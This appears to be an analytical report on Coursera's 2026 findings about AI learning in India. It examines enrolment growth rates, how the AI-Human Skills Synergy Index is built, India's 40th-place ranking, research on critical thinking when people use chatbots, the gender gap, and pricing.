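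A course on agentic workflows might have students automate part of an accounts department. The AI system compares each invoice with the purchase order, drafts a query to the supplier if they differ and queues the invoice for payment if they match. The students have to divide the job into steps, connect the system to the accounting software and decide where a person must approve the result. In *Forces shaping the future of learning and jobs in 2026*, Coursera's Ashutosh Gupta predicted that knowing the right prompts would no longer be enough as companies adopted such systems. One in three Indian AI users already works with AI agents on multi-step tasks, twice the global average, according to Microsoft figures in Business Today's *Who is the “Frontier Professional”?* (2026).

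Prompting is a more basic skill, in which a beginner learns to replace "summarise this report" with a request that names the reader, the length and the figures to include, and then to check the summary against the original. Google AI Essentials teaches this, and The Siasat Daily lists two other introductions that were popular in India in 2025, Generative AI for Everyone and Generative AI: Introduction and Applications.

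Coursera counts prompting among India's trending skills, but the Indian coverage gives no growth rate for it. CRN India's *Enterprises accelerating AI fluency and leaning in on human skills* reports that prompting grew by 1,526 per cent among Udemy's learners in India, to about 16 times the earlier level. That figure comes from Udemy's business customers and an earlier period, so it doesn't show that prompting outgrew AI security in Coursera's count.

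The table sets India's growth by subject beside figures from IT-Online, Arab News and Daily Tribune.

| Year-on-year growth | India | South Africa | Saudi Arabia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI security | 296% | 236% | 224% | 567% |
| Agentic workflows | 238% | 195% | 182% | 376% |
| GenAI | 125% | 161% | 76% | 203% |
| All AI courses | 57% | 75% | 39% | 91% |

The order is the same in all four countries, so India's shift towards specialised subjects looks like part of a worldwide trend. AI security enrolments also rose by 312 per cent in Britain and by an average of 258 per cent in Europe, according to FE News.

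These rates don't mean that most Indian learners are specialising. At six enrolments a minute, India had about 3.2 million GenAI enrolments a year, and growth of 125 per cent would add about 3.9 million. AI security, which grew by 296 per cent, would have had to start from about 1.3 million enrolments to add as many. That seems unlikely, even though FE News describes it as the sixth most popular skill worldwide and it is no longer a tiny subject. Its growth rate is probably high partly because it started from a small number.

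The 57 per cent growth for all AI courses is an average across subjects, weighted by their size, so GenAI can grow by 125 per cent if other subjects grow more slowly. If GenAI accounted for 30 of every 100 Indian AI enrolments in the earlier year, growth of 125 per cent would take those 30 to 67.5. For the total to reach 157, the other 70 would have to rise to 89.5, an increase of 28 per cent. If GenAI accounted for 40 of the 100, the other 60 would have grown by only 12 per cent. IT-Online's list of AI themes includes data and analytics, an established subject whose enrolments are unlikely to double in a year.

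### The skills that Indians combine

Coursera also looked at which AI skills and human skills the same people study. Raj names two pairings for India. One combines prompting with communication and presentation, and the other combines building AI workflows with innovation. According to Business Standard, learners use the first pairing to improve their instructions and evaluate the AI's output, and the second to develop practical applications. For instance, a marketing manager who has studied prompting and communication might give the model more detail about an advertisement's audience and notice sooner that the draft has the wrong tone.

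According to IT-Online, Coursera looked for skills that learners develop together "more distinctively than the global average", so these pairings may not be the most common in India. Suppose 10 per cent of AI learners also study critical thinking, both in India and worldwide, while 2 per cent in India combine prompting with communication, against 1 per cent worldwide. Prompting with communication would be the distinctive pairing in India, even though five times as many learners there combine AI with critical thinking.

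On its web page for the report, Coursera instead describes the combinations as those that learners "most frequently build together". This different measure would usually give a different list. The published national lists vary so much that they look more like the distinctive kind. Britain's includes GenAI with ethics and governance, while Saudi Arabia's includes both GenAI with people management and machine learning with emotional intelligence.

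Critical thinking is in the British and South African pairings but not in either of India's. Indians could still combine AI and critical thinking as often as anyone else, because the pairings show only what is distinctive about each country, so the absence is not evidence that Indians study AI without learning to question it. A pairing also shows only that the same people studied both subjects, possibly months apart, not that they use the two together at work. The overlap between AI and human skills also counts towards India's score in the AI-Human Skills Synergy Index.

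### The argument for a human-skills gap

Business Standard wrote of a gap between India's rapid adoption of AI learning and its development of the human skills needed to apply AI. Raj reported Coursera's view that slower growth in human-skills learning showed a need to strengthen critical thinking, problem-solving and innovation. Getting from enrolments to a shortage of ability takes four premises:

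1. Enrolments in human-skills courses are growing more slowly in India than worldwide.
2. Slower growth in enrolments means weaker skills.
3. Courses are where people acquire these skills.
4. Work with AI requires these skills.

Enrolments in all three human skills grew more slowly in India than worldwide. Critical thinking enrolments, for instance, grew by 65 per cent in India and 107 per cent globally. But AI enrolments also grew more slowly in India. If India had matched the global rates, it would have ended the year with 6 per cent more enrolments in AI, 7 per cent more in innovation, 25 per cent more in critical thinking and 46 per cent more in complex problem-solving. Innovation therefore lagged hardly more than AI did, while critical thinking and complex problem-solving lagged much more.

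Critical thinking and innovation courses both grew faster in India than AI courses as a whole, and complex problem-solving grew almost as fast, so Indians weren't dropping human skills in favour of AI. Growth in human-skills courses was slow only compared with GenAI and the newer specialisms. However, learners elsewhere moved towards critical thinking much more strongly. Relative to all AI courses, critical-thinking enrolments rose by 24 per cent worldwide and by 5 per cent in India.

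The weakest premise is that slower growth means weaker skills, since enrolment can grow slowly from a high level. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 learners in one country take a critical-thinking course, and 20 of every 1,000 in another. If enrolment grows at India's 65 per cent in the first country and at the global 107 per cent in the second, the figures become 66 and about 41. The first country is still well ahead, and at these rates the second would need about three years to catch up.

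Coursera has previously published proficiency levels for Indian learners, though not in critical thinking. According to Business Today, its 2025 report put their proficiency at 18 per cent in business, 22 per cent in technology and 20 per cent in data science, and ranked India 89th in the world for overall skills. If Indian learners are as far behind in critical thinking as in those subjects, India does have a gap. That gap would be a concern whether enrolments grew by 65 per cent or by 107 per cent, because it would reflect learners' proficiency rather than enrolment growth.

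Course enrolments may grow quickly because people and employers feel they lack a skill. British enrolments in all three human skills rose quickly, and 38 per cent of British businesses said in a survey that shortages of such skills were holding back productivity and growth, according to FE News.

The rates also vary too much between countries and between skills to be a good guide to ability. The Nigerian figures in the table come from Whitehead's article on Ghana and Nigeria.

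| Growth in enrolments | Critical thinking | Complex problem-solving | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 65% | 55% | 62% |
| World | 107% | 126% | 74% |
| United Kingdom | 111% | 120% | 78% |
| South Africa | 132% | 28% | 19% |
| Nigeria | 113% | 59% | 6% |
| Philippines | 79% | 220% | 94% |

Differences in enrolment growth between countries probably reflect things like a popular new course, a large employer or university signing up its people, or a small starting number. If they measured a gap in human skills, South Africans would be doing better than the world at critical thinking and far worse at solving complex problems, and Filipinos the reverse, which is hard to believe of two abilities that overlap so much. India's enrolment rose by more than half in all three subjects, and its three rates are within ten points of one another, which no other country in the table comes close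 to. That pattern is arguably less worrying than Nigeria's growth of 113%, 59% and 6%.

The premise about courses is doubtful too. People also learn to weigh evidence and solve problems at school, at university and in jobs where mistakes have consequences. An engineer who has spent ten years finding faults in power stations may be excellent at complex problem-solving without having taken a course with that name. A beginners' GenAI course may also teach critical thinking by showing people how to check an AI's answers, but Coursera counts the enrolment as GenAI.

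Growth in critical-thinking enrolments on Coursera also depends heavily on who is studying. In January, FE News' *Demand for critical thinking skills surges up to 185%* reported this growth among people whose employer, university or government pays for their access. It was 91 per cent for those studying IT, 101 per cent for software and product development, 168 per cent for data and 185 per cent for GenAI. The gap between the highest and lowest figures is 94 points, more than twice the 42-point difference between India and the world. A country with many IT learners might therefore show slower growth in critical thinking whatever its people's abilities. That can't be the whole explanation for India, since even the IT group's enrolments grew faster than India's 65 per cent.

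### Critical thinking and the use of AI

The remaining premise, that work with AI requires human skills, has the best support. FE News cites the accounting firm PwC, which found that new tasks in jobs exposed to AI were 2.5 times as likely to call for judgement, empathy or creativity as tasks in less exposed jobs. Tredger (2026), in *AI drives SA's learning demand as enrolments surge 75%*, quotes the South African consultant Johan Steyn, who argues that AI's entire value depends on people who can interpret it and question its assumptions. These are claims about what jobs need, but researchers have also tested whether people who think more critically get better results with AI, and found a modest link.

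The most direct test comes from Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*. They wrote a 13-item questionnaire about how far people check what an AI tells them, want to understand how it works and reflect on the consequences of relying on it. In the last of six studies, 191 adults completed the questionnaire and then judged 12 statements from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the statements were true. Some linked to a useful source, while others had an irrelevant link, a broken one or none.

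Each extra point on the questionnaire was associated with accuracy 6.9 percentage points higher, slightly less than one more correct answer out of 12. Questionnaire scores accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The study was correlational, so people who already knew more may have scored higher on both measures.

High scorers' advantage was largest, at 10.3 points, when the chatbot gave no useful source. When there was a working link to the evidence, it was only 3.5 points and not statistically significant. Lau and colleagues counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, and high scorers were less likely to choose it when they had no good source. Some of their advantage could therefore come from being more willing to commit to an answer, which isn't always good when the evidence is missing.

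In an earlier study, Lau and colleagues found no link between scores on the questionnaire and on the Cognitive Reflection Task, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. They argue that the puzzles depend on numeracy and familiarity and have little to do with judging AI output. If they are right, general reasoning skill may not carry over to checking a chatbot's claims, and a general course in critical thinking might help less with AI than Coursera assumes.

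An experiment on tutoring decisions in *AI Knows Best?* (2025) shows why checking AI suggestions matters. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than people who had no AI help. They followed its wrong suggestions even more often when it added written reasoning, a medium-sized effect (partial eta squared of 0.086).

Other studies examine the reverse question, whether using AI weakens critical thinking. In a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, summarised in *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026), Lee and colleagues found that people with more confidence in GenAI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in themselves reported more. They also found that thinking shifted from producing work to checking and combining the AI's output. Gerlich's larger study had 666 participants, but the review *When AI performs, what remains?*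 (2026) notes that it was correlational, relied on self-reported critical thinking and needed a correction after publication. Self-reports are a common weakness in this field, and *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that few studies combine everyday AI habits with an objective test of unaided reasoning.

If AI use and critical thinking affect each other, Coursera's division between AI skills and human skills is harder to maintain. Lau and colleagues cite an experiment by Gerlich in which unguided AI use encouraged people to rely on AI to think for them without improving their reasoning, while structured prompting led them to reason more critically. A good prompting course might therefore also teach some critical thinking, though its enrolments would count only towards AI skills.

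The evidence on short courses is mixed. Puppart and Aru's *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in which one group of high-school students read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. Both this group and a group that had not read the text then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students accepted the wrong recommendations 52.1 per cent of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. It made students more likely to ignore correct recommendations, so they became more suspicious of ChatGPT but no better at telling when it was wrong.

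*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found, more encouragingly, that students regulated their use of a language model better during a science task after an AI-literacy intervention. A lesson can apparently change how students work with AI, but reading about a chatbot's faults may not be enough. Both studies involved students doing specific tasks, so their results may not apply to, for example, an Indian accountant taking a Coursera course in critical thinking. They also measured what people did after the teaching, while Coursera's 65 per cent figure is based only on sign-ups.

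## The AI and human skills index and India's 40th place

India ranked 40th of 98 countries in the AI-Human Skills Synergy Index, which rates governments as well as learners. The Indian government rates well, so Indian learners probably scored only around the middle of the table. A year earlier, Coursera ranked India 89th of 109 countries for skills, but that ranking depended mostly on economic statistics, so the change doesn't show that Indians' skills improved.

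### How Coursera builds the index

Learner data make up 60 per cent of a country's score. The other 40 per cent comes from the Government AI Readiness Index 2025, compiled by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that advises governments.

Business Standard lists three measures in the learner part of the index. Proficiency is how well learners perform in AI and in human skills such as critical thinking. Overlap is the proportion who study both. Breadth is the range of skills they study. Coursera's web page lists the same three measures but doesn't give their weights, so readers can't recalculate any country's score.

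The three factors behind the ranking do not include enrolment totals or growth rates, so India's 12 GenAI enrolments a minute did not directly raise its rank. The Philippines ranked 23 places below India even though its AI enrolments grew faster.

Proficiency is the hardest of the three to measure. The web page doesn't explain how Coursera estimates it, but the company probably still uses the method described in its 2025 report. In that method, a language model links each course to the skills it teaches. An algorithm based on Glicko, a rating system devised for chess, then estimates people's skills from their results on quizzes and programming assignments.

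In chess, beating a strong opponent raises a player's rating more than beating a weak one. Coursera's version presumably treats each question as an opponent, so answering a hard question correctly raises a learner's rating more than answering an easy one. On the usual chess scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to take about 76 per cent of the points, so a learner rated 200 points above a question would have about a 76 per cent chance of getting it right. Glicko also tracks how uncertain each rating is, so a new answer changes a learner's rating more after five questions than after 500.

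Coursera then combined the individual scores into a score for each country and converted it to a percentile, which shows how the country ranks against the others. In 2025, a country needed at least 250 learners in three skill areas to get a score in a subject such as technology.

The algorithm can't score someone who watches every video but never takes a quiz. Percentiles also don't show how large the gaps are, so a country at the 25th percentile might be far behind one at the 50th or only a few quiz questions behind.

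Accounts differ on whether the learner part of the index includes Udemy. Coursera's web page attributes it to "Coursera learning signals", and Khaleej Times to the behaviour of Coursera learners. Business Standard and the British publicity in FE News describe the index as drawing on a subset of learners on both platforms.

The index probably uses data from Coursera alone, at least for proficiency. Coursera's web page names both platforms when it describes the report as a whole, but only Coursera when it describes what goes into the index. Proficiency scoring also requires graded assessments linked to particular skills, whereas Udemy's usual certificate requires only finishing the lectures. Overlap and breadth could be calculated from enrolment records, so Udemy's learners may count towards those. "Coursera" on the web page may also simply mean the merged company.

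Whether the index covers only Coursera matters for India because Udemy probably accounts for more than half of the country's GenAI enrolments.

### India's position

The top ten, in order, were Germany, France, Japan, South Korea, Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates, the Netherlands, the United States, Spain and Singapore. India was 12th in the Asia-Pacific region.

Coursera sorts the countries into four tiers: leading, competitive, emerging and lagging. The leading tier ends with Saudi Arabia in 25th place. India is in the competitive tier, along with Pakistan (47th) and Bangladesh (50th). The Philippines, ranked 63rd in the world and 16th in Asia-Pacific (Gadgets Magazine, *PHILIPPINES RANKS 63RD IN COURSERA'S NEW AI-HUMAN SKILLS INDEX*, 2026), is almost certainly in the emerging tier.

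India was therefore ahead of 58 of the other 97 countries and 15 places short of the leading tier. Business Standard took the rank as a sign of the human-skills gap, but a combined rank can't show that, because India could be 40th due to weak human skills, weak AI skills, few people studying both, or a mix of these.

### How government readiness changes a rank

Suppose two invented countries, Arden and Belmar, both score 60 out of 100 for their learners, but Arden's government scores 90 for readiness and Belmar's scores 40.

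- Arden: 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 90 = 72
- Belmar: 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52

If the 98 countries' scores were spread evenly from 85 down to 20, Arden would rank about 20th, in the leading tier, and Belmar about 50th, at the bottom of the competitive tier, even though their learners are equally skilled. To catch up without any change in its government, Belmar would have to raise its learner score from 60 to 93.

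Britain ranked 19th overall, according to FE News, with government readiness in the 97th percentile but learners' AI proficiency in only the 24th. If the learner part measured only AI proficiency and Coursera scored everything in percentiles, Britain's total would be 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 97, or about 53. That would be a mid-table score, so British learners must have done much better on the other measures for Britain to rank 19th. AI proficiency may also make up only a tenth of the total, if the three learner measures have equal weight and proficiency is half AI and half human skills.

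Colombia, which ranked 51st, has the opposite pattern. ENTER.CO reported that the country's learners are above the world average but its readiness is below it.

Oxford Insights sets out to measure how far a government can use AI to benefit the public, according to Credit Libanais, a Lebanese bank that summarised the 2025 edition. Its 69 indicators fall under six headings:

- policy capacity, or whether the government can design and carry out AI policies
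- governance, or whether it has clear principles for developing and adopting AI
- infrastructure, such as computing power
- the public sector's own use of AI
- the development and spread of AI across the economy
- resilience

India ranked 27th in the Oxford Insights index and led South and Central Asia, according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau (2026). The index rated 195 countries, so India was in the top seventh, though TelecomLive's *India's AI ambition risks outrunning its readiness* treats the rank as middling.

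The table compares the two indexes for countries whose readiness rank is known. The first three readiness ranks come from Context.ph (2026). The Philippines' rank comes from BusinessWorld's *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (2025), and Egypt's from Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*.

| | Government readiness, 2025 (of 195) | Coursera's index, 2026 (of 98) |
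|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 19 |
| France | 3 | 2 |
| India | 27 | 40 |
| Philippines | 49 | 63 |
| Egypt | 51 | 43 |

Egypt and the Philippines had almost the same readiness scores, 57.5 and 57.76, but Egypt ranked 20 places higher. Nearly all of that difference must come from the learner data.

Coursera's Indian publicity seems to have included no component scores, but India's readiness rank allows a rough estimate of its learner score. If all 26 countries ahead of India on readiness are among the 98 in Coursera's index, India would be ahead of about 72 per cent of the 98 on readiness, compared with about 59 per cent on the whole index. Treating both percentages as scores, India's learner score would be (59 − 0.4 × 72) ÷ 0.6, or about 50. If some of the 26 are missing from the index, India's readiness percentile would be higher and its estimated learner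 score lower.

The estimate is crude because it relies on ranks rather than scores, but comparisons with other countries also suggest that India's learners did not do especially well. Egypt ranked 24 places below India on readiness but only three places below it overall. India led its region on readiness, so Pakistan and Bangladesh were also behind it on that measure, yet they finished only seven and ten places below it overall. Egyptian learners probably outscored Indian ones, and Pakistani and Bangladeshi learners may have too.

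### Whether readiness belongs in a measure of skills

Coursera includes government readiness because it wants to assess both people's abilities and "the conditions for applying those skills at scale". Those conditions matter because a hospital analyst who has learned to build AI tools can't do much with them if the hospital has no usable data or the law on patient records is unclear.

But readiness can also change without anyone learning anything. A government could raise its country's place in an index of "AI-human skills" by writing a good AI strategy and carrying it out. Egypt scored a perfect 100 for policy capacity, as did Britain, Serbia and Australia.

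The readiness score also covers only some of the conditions that matter. Johan Steyn, a South African consultant, pointed out in ITWeb that the index measures learning, not whether an economy can use it. Adding a government rating only partly solves that problem, because most learners will use their skills at companies, which may not be prepared even if the government is.

Government readiness therefore belongs in an estimate of how much a country could gain from AI, but not in a measure of its people's skills. Publishing the two parts separately would serve both purposes. Coursera clearly has the separate figures, since it gave some for Britain.

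### Which people the scores describe

The learner part describes people who chose to use the platform, and the kind of people who do so varies between countries. A country can therefore look less skilled than another only because more of its people are studying on Coursera. For example, two countries might each have 1,000 people, of whom 100 would score 80 on a test and 900 would score 40. If all 100 skilled people and 100 of the others use Coursera in the first country, its users average 60. If all 100 skilled people and 400 of the others use it in the second, its users average 48.

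An influx of beginners can lower the average in the same way. Suppose a country has 100 experienced learners who score 70, and 100 beginners join and improve from 20 to 40. The average falls from 70 to 55, although nobody has become less skilled. This may affect India, because several of its most popular GenAI courses are for beginners.

The size of India's user base does not fully explain its rank, though. ETV Bharat's *India Lags In Global Skill Proficiency But Leads In AI Learning* (2025) reports that India had 28.4 million Coursera learners in 2025, more than all of Europe. It now has about 34 million, but that is only 2.4 per cent of its population. The United Arab Emirates had 1.3 million learners in a population of about 11 million, and 13 per cent of its labour force was active on Coursera. By that measure its user base is much less selective than India's, yet it came sixth, which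 would be very hard with a low learner score.

The ranking depends on who the users are. Indian learners had a median age of 31 in 2025, against 34 worldwide and 36 in the United Arab Emirates, so they probably had less work experience. But age can't be the main explanation, because Egypt's median was 30. Differences in education, English proficiency and course level could all matter, and Coursera would have to compare similar learners in different countries to separate their effects.

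Selection may affect the other two learner measures differently. If breadth means the number of skills that a country's learners study between them, India has an advantage, because almost everything in the catalogue will be studied by some of its 34 million learners. Size gives no advantage if breadth means the number of skills a typical learner studies. Coursera says learning should span "a broad taxonomy", which could mean either.

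### From 89th to 40th

In 2025 Coursera published two rankings of 109 countries. India was 89th for skills in business, technology and data science, and 46th in the AI Maturity Index, which was meant to show how prepared countries were to benefit from AI.

Only a quarter of the skills ranking came from Coursera's learners. The rest was split equally among four outside measures: the Global Innovation Index, labour force participation, the World Bank's Human Capital Index (which estimates how productive a child born today will be, given the country's health and education) and GDP per person. The table compares India's figures with the averages for two of Coursera's tiers that year.

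| | India | "Competitive" countries (29th–55th) | "Lagging" countries (83rd–109th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coursera proficiency, percentile | 25 | 63 | 22 |
| Global Innovation Index | 38.1 | 36.4 | 21.4 |
| Labour force participation | 57.9% | 73.5% | 57.4% |
| Human Capital Index | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| GDP per person | $2,481 | $21,444 | $2,838 |

India scored above the average for competitive countries on innovation, but close to the average for lagging countries on everything else. Even a large improvement in Indian learners' quiz results would have had a limited effect on the country's rank, because income, employment, health and schooling counted for so much in the index.

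India's 2025 proficiency scores in the three subjects, which ranged from 18 to 22 per cent, are percentiles rather than test marks. India ranked 90th of 109 countries in business, 86th in technology and 88th in data science. Coursera applied the same 25/75 formula to each subject, so these figures also depended mostly on the outside measures. The 25th percentile in the table is still low, but it is a better guide to the learners themselves.

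For the 2026 index, Coursera raised the weight of learner data from 25 to 60 per cent and measured overlap and breadth as well as proficiency. It replaced GDP, labour force participation, human capital and innovation with government AI readiness, where India is strong. It also ranked 11 fewer countries. Any of these changes could have moved India's rank a long way even if skills in India had stayed the same.

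Other countries' ranks moved just as sharply.

| | Skills, 2025 (of 109) | AI maturity, 2025 (of 109) | AI and human skills, 2026 (of 98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Germany | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 38 | 32 | 6 |
| Egypt | 87 | 86 | 43 |
| Philippines | 88 | 60 | 63 |
| India | 89 | 46 | 40 |
| Bangladesh | 96 | 92 | 50 |
| Pakistan | 105 | 91 | 47 |

India's rise from 89th to 40th doesn't show an equally large improvement in skills, because national skills don't change that fast. In the same year, Pakistan rose 58 places and Switzerland fell. Britain made a similar jump a year earlier, from 45th to 22nd, when Coursera gave outside data more weight. FE News' *UK climbs global skills leaderboard, scoring high on AI maturity* presented that jump as progress in skills.

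The AI Maturity Index is a somewhat closer match for the new index, because both include a rating of national preparedness for AI. Two-thirds of the Maturity Index came from the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, a sixth from the number of AI research papers relative to the working population, and a sixth from Coursera's data on AI enrolments and proficiency. India scored 49.3 on the IMF's measure, above the average of 42.1 for emerging and developing economies, according to the Press Information Bureau.

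India's relative position in the two indexes is almost the same. It was ahead of 58 per cent of the countries in the 2025 maturity ranking and 59 per cent of those in the 2026 index. The formulas are very different, so India's performance may have changed, but these percentages are evidence against a leap. The bigger change was among India's neighbours. Pakistan was 45 places behind India for AI maturity and is now seven behind, perhaps because its learners do relatively well and learner data now count for much more.

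To find out whether India had improved, Coursera could apply the 2026 formula to the previous year's data and publish both results.

### Other measures of AI skill in India

India does much better in Stanford University's AI Index. Governance Now's *AI@Work* (2026) reports that the index found the relative penetration of AI skills in India to be 2.5 times the global average across the same occupations. Stanford bases this measure on the skills that people list on LinkedIn. For example, if AI skills made up 4 per cent of the skills listed by software engineers worldwide and 10 per cent of those listed by Indian software engineers, the ratio for that occupation would be 2.5.

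Because the figure compares people in the same occupations, India's large number of software engineers can't raise it by itself. But LinkedIn's members in India are mostly professionals, and nobody tests them on the skills they list. An Indian engineer may also have more reason to advertise AI skills than a German one, if more employers in India are hiring for them. So the 2.5 is reasonable evidence that AI skills are common among Indian professionals, but weak evidence of how good those skills are.

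Stanford also ranked India third for AI "vibrancy", behind the United States and China. That ranking measures the strength of a country's AI sector, including research, talent and the economy. A country can have a few hundred thousand excellent AI specialists while most of its workers can't use the technology.

The university-ranking company QS placed India 13th of 89 countries for its readiness for an AI economy, according to EducationWorld's *India ranks 13th globally for AI economy readiness*. India got a perfect score for economic capacity, which reflects growth and investment, but came 18th for how well graduates' skills match employers' needs and 73rd for human capital. As in Coursera's index, India ranks higher overall than on some of the measures that concern people.

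Employers' own assessments are more modest. Business Today's *India is racing ahead in AI adoption* (2026) describes a Deloitte survey in which 56 per cent of Indian respondents had put AI into use at scale in strategy and operations, against 39 per cent worldwide. But only 0 to 4 per cent of respondents, depending on the business function, gave their organisation's AI expertise the top rating. These ratings are opinions about organisations rather than tests of staff, and companies that use AI heavily may have become more aware of their own limitations.

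A study discussed by SAPinsider found that people starting their careers were highly proficient with AI but had gaps in judgement and in orchestration, the coordination of AI tools and tasks. This supports Coursera's concern about human skills better than slow enrolment growth does, because it concerns ability. However, the study covers only early-career workers, who may develop judgement with experience.

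The rankings place India from third to 40th because they measure different things. None of them tested a representative sample of Indians. The OECD tests random samples of adults in literacy and numeracy in many countries. A similar survey could ask people to use an AI system for ordinary tasks, including some the system would get wrong, and compare Indians with people elsewhere, whether or not they had a Coursera account.

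## Who enrols in India and why

India leads the world in GenAI enrolments mostly because of its large population. It has 12 enrolments a minute, and would have eight or nine if Indians of working age enrolled at the world's average rate. Bulk enrolment by employers and universities and worry about jobs probably account for some of the other three or four. Government programmes are too small to explain much, and courses in Indian languages do not seem to be a major cause either.

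### The learners

About 34 million people in India had a Coursera account by February 2026, up from the 31 million that Education21's *India ranks 89th globally, sees surge in demand for AI* (2025) reported the previous August. Indians enrolled in GenAI courses on Coursera at a rate of three to five a minute, which comes to roughly 0.9 to 1.4 million enrolments between those dates. So about half of the three million new account holders, and probably more, did not join a GenAI course in that time.

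The median Indian learner was 31 in 2025, but those who take GenAI courses are probably younger. Aryan (2025), in *Demand for GenAI skills rises in India with 2.6 million Coursera learners*, reported that most were "freshers" (new graduates entering the job market) and chose courses on the basics. People who wanted to retrain tended to pick machine learning, design or GenAI for software development.

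In 2025, 52 per cent of Indian users accessed Coursera on a mobile device, according to Business Today (2025). Coursera's chief technology officer, Mustafa Furniturewala, said in Rediff's *AI Learning Surges in India* (2026) that most Indian learners preferred to use their phones and that they liked courses where they build apps and write code with GenAI. Coding on a phone is awkward, while short videos and quizzes work well on one, so the learners who prefer phones and those who like these courses may be different people.

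### The gender gap

Shinde reported in *India leads global GenAI adoption, but women's participation remains low* that women made up 29.6 per cent of India's GenAI enrolments but 40 per cent of its Coursera learners. Women's GenAI enrolments grew by 296 per cent in 2024 and men's by 191 per cent, which implies that women's share was about 24 per cent the year before.

Women's share of generative AI enrolments in India rose by another 2.2 percentage points in 2025, according to Coursera (2026), which would bring it to about 32 per cent. The worldwide share rose from 32 to 36 per cent, so India narrowed its gender gap but fell further behind the global figure. Women's share fell by 0.9 points in the United States and by 1.8 points in Britain. In Hyderabad, one of India's software centres, it reached 37 per cent, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Women Begin To Narrow AI Learning Gap In Hyderabad*.

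Coursera attributes the gender gap in enrolment to women's low confidence, lack of time and a shortage of female role models. Part of its evidence for low confidence is that introductory GenAI courses are popular among Indian women. This is weak evidence, because most Indian GenAI learners take introductory courses.

The gender gap also extends beyond AI. Women made up only 26 per cent of India's enrolments in Professional Certificates, which train people for particular jobs, a smaller share than in GenAI courses. Fewer Indian women than men are in paid work, which alone could make them less likely to take job-focused courses.

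Coursera also argues that practical courses attract more women than technical ones. Deccan Chronicle's figures only partly support this. Women made up 48.2 per cent of enrolments in an Adobe course on creating content with GenAI. Their share was 38.9 per cent in Google AI Essentials, which is also practical, and 37.3 per cent in an Amazon course on the fundamentals of machine learning. The courses with the highest shares of women were in content, social media and design, so the field may matter more than how practical the course is.

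### Enrolment per head

Coursera records 12 GenAI enrolments a minute in India, or about 6.3 million a year. That is a little over six for every 1,000 of the country's nearly one billion people aged 15 to 64. The worldwide rate of 45 a minute is about 4.5 per 1,000. Working-age Indians therefore enrol about 40 per cent more often than the world average, though that average includes many countries where few people study online.

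Americans probably enrol in generative AI courses at a higher rate than Indians do. Coursera recorded three GenAI enrolments a minute in India in 2025, or 1.6 over the year for every 1,000 people of working age. The United States, with about 220 million people of working age, would match that rate with one enrolment every 90 seconds. It is Coursera's largest market overall, so its true rate is very likely higher.

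Comparable GenAI enrolment counts for other countries are hard to find. The closest substitute is the number of registered learners. Coursera had 31 million in India and 170 million worldwide in August 2025, according to Education21. Both figures come to a little over 30 for every 1,000 people of working age, so India is about average by this measure, which suggests that Indians are not unusually keen on online courses in general. However, the figures count accounts rather than enrolments, and Indians may use their accounts for GenAI courses more than other people do.

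Furniturewala told Sangani that India's demand comes from the size of its workforce and the urgency of adapting to new technology. Workforce size accounts for most of the enrolments. India has about 19 per cent of the world's working-age people, and a proportional share of 45 enrolments a minute would be about 8.5.

Enrolments doubled while the population grew by only about 1 per cent, so India's size doesn't explain the increase. Size also doesn't explain why India is first for GenAI courses but second, behind the United States, for Coursera courses in general, because a large workforce should raise enrolments in accounting as much as in AI.

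### Prices and free courses

Coursera introduced Indian prices and free previews in September 2025. The previews covered the first module of nearly every course, and a subscription to Coursera Plus started at 2,099 rupees a month, according to Telangana Today's *Coursera launches free course previews, localised pricing for India* (2025). The list price for a year was 13,999 rupees, which Coursera cut to 7,499 in a sale that ended in January 2026. At 90 rupees to the dollar, the list price is about $156, compared with $399 for American subscribers.

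That is still expensive for most Indians. The list price is about 6 per cent of India's GDP per person, whereas $399 is about 0.5 per cent of America's. Free material probably attracts more new graduates than the discount does, and Coursera also offers financial aid.

The timing fits, because the new prices and previews covered the last seven months of the year in which enrolments rose. If Coursera counts someone who opens a preview as enrolled, the previews could have raised the count directly. However, the changes applied to nearly the whole catalogue, so they can't explain why Indian enrolments rose by 125 per cent in GenAI but by only 57 per cent in all AI courses. Coursera also adjusted its prices in other emerging markets, so cheaper courses don't set India apart from the Philippines, for example.

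None of this bears on Udemy, which has its own prices and probably supplied more than half of India's GenAI enrolments.

### Indian languages and Indian institutions

Furniturewala told Business Standard, in an interview carried by Rediff, that machine translation and dubbing had helped speed up learning in India. Coursera reported that 1.3 million learners had made 3.8 million enrolments in AI-translated courses, and that the most engaged were in Mexico, Colombia, Saudi Arabia, Peru and Spain. Dubbing was most popular in Colombia, Brazil, Mexico, Spain and Chile. But India is on neither list, despite having more learners than any of these countries. The most likely reason is that Indians who use Coursera tend to be graduates who have already studied in English.

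Translation could increase enrolment further by opening the courses to Indians who don't read English comfortably, but it doesn't explain the growth so far.

Coursera has 18 university partners in India, including the Indian Institutes of Technology at Bombay, Guwahati and Roorkee, according to Aryan, and about 3,500 of the platform's 12,000 courses come from India. In October 2026, Coursera's Ashutosh Gupta told Business Standard that sign-ups for professional AI courses were growing especially strongly at reputed colleges and universities.

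The GenAI courses that Coursera names as favourites in India are mostly from American providers, with Google AI Essentials prominent among them in IANS's *India records 3 GenAI enrollments every minute* (2025). A certificate from an Indian Institute of Technology may well persuade a professional to pay for a longer programme, but it probably explains much less of the enrolment total, in which a free introduction counts as much as a six-month programme.

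### Employers and universities

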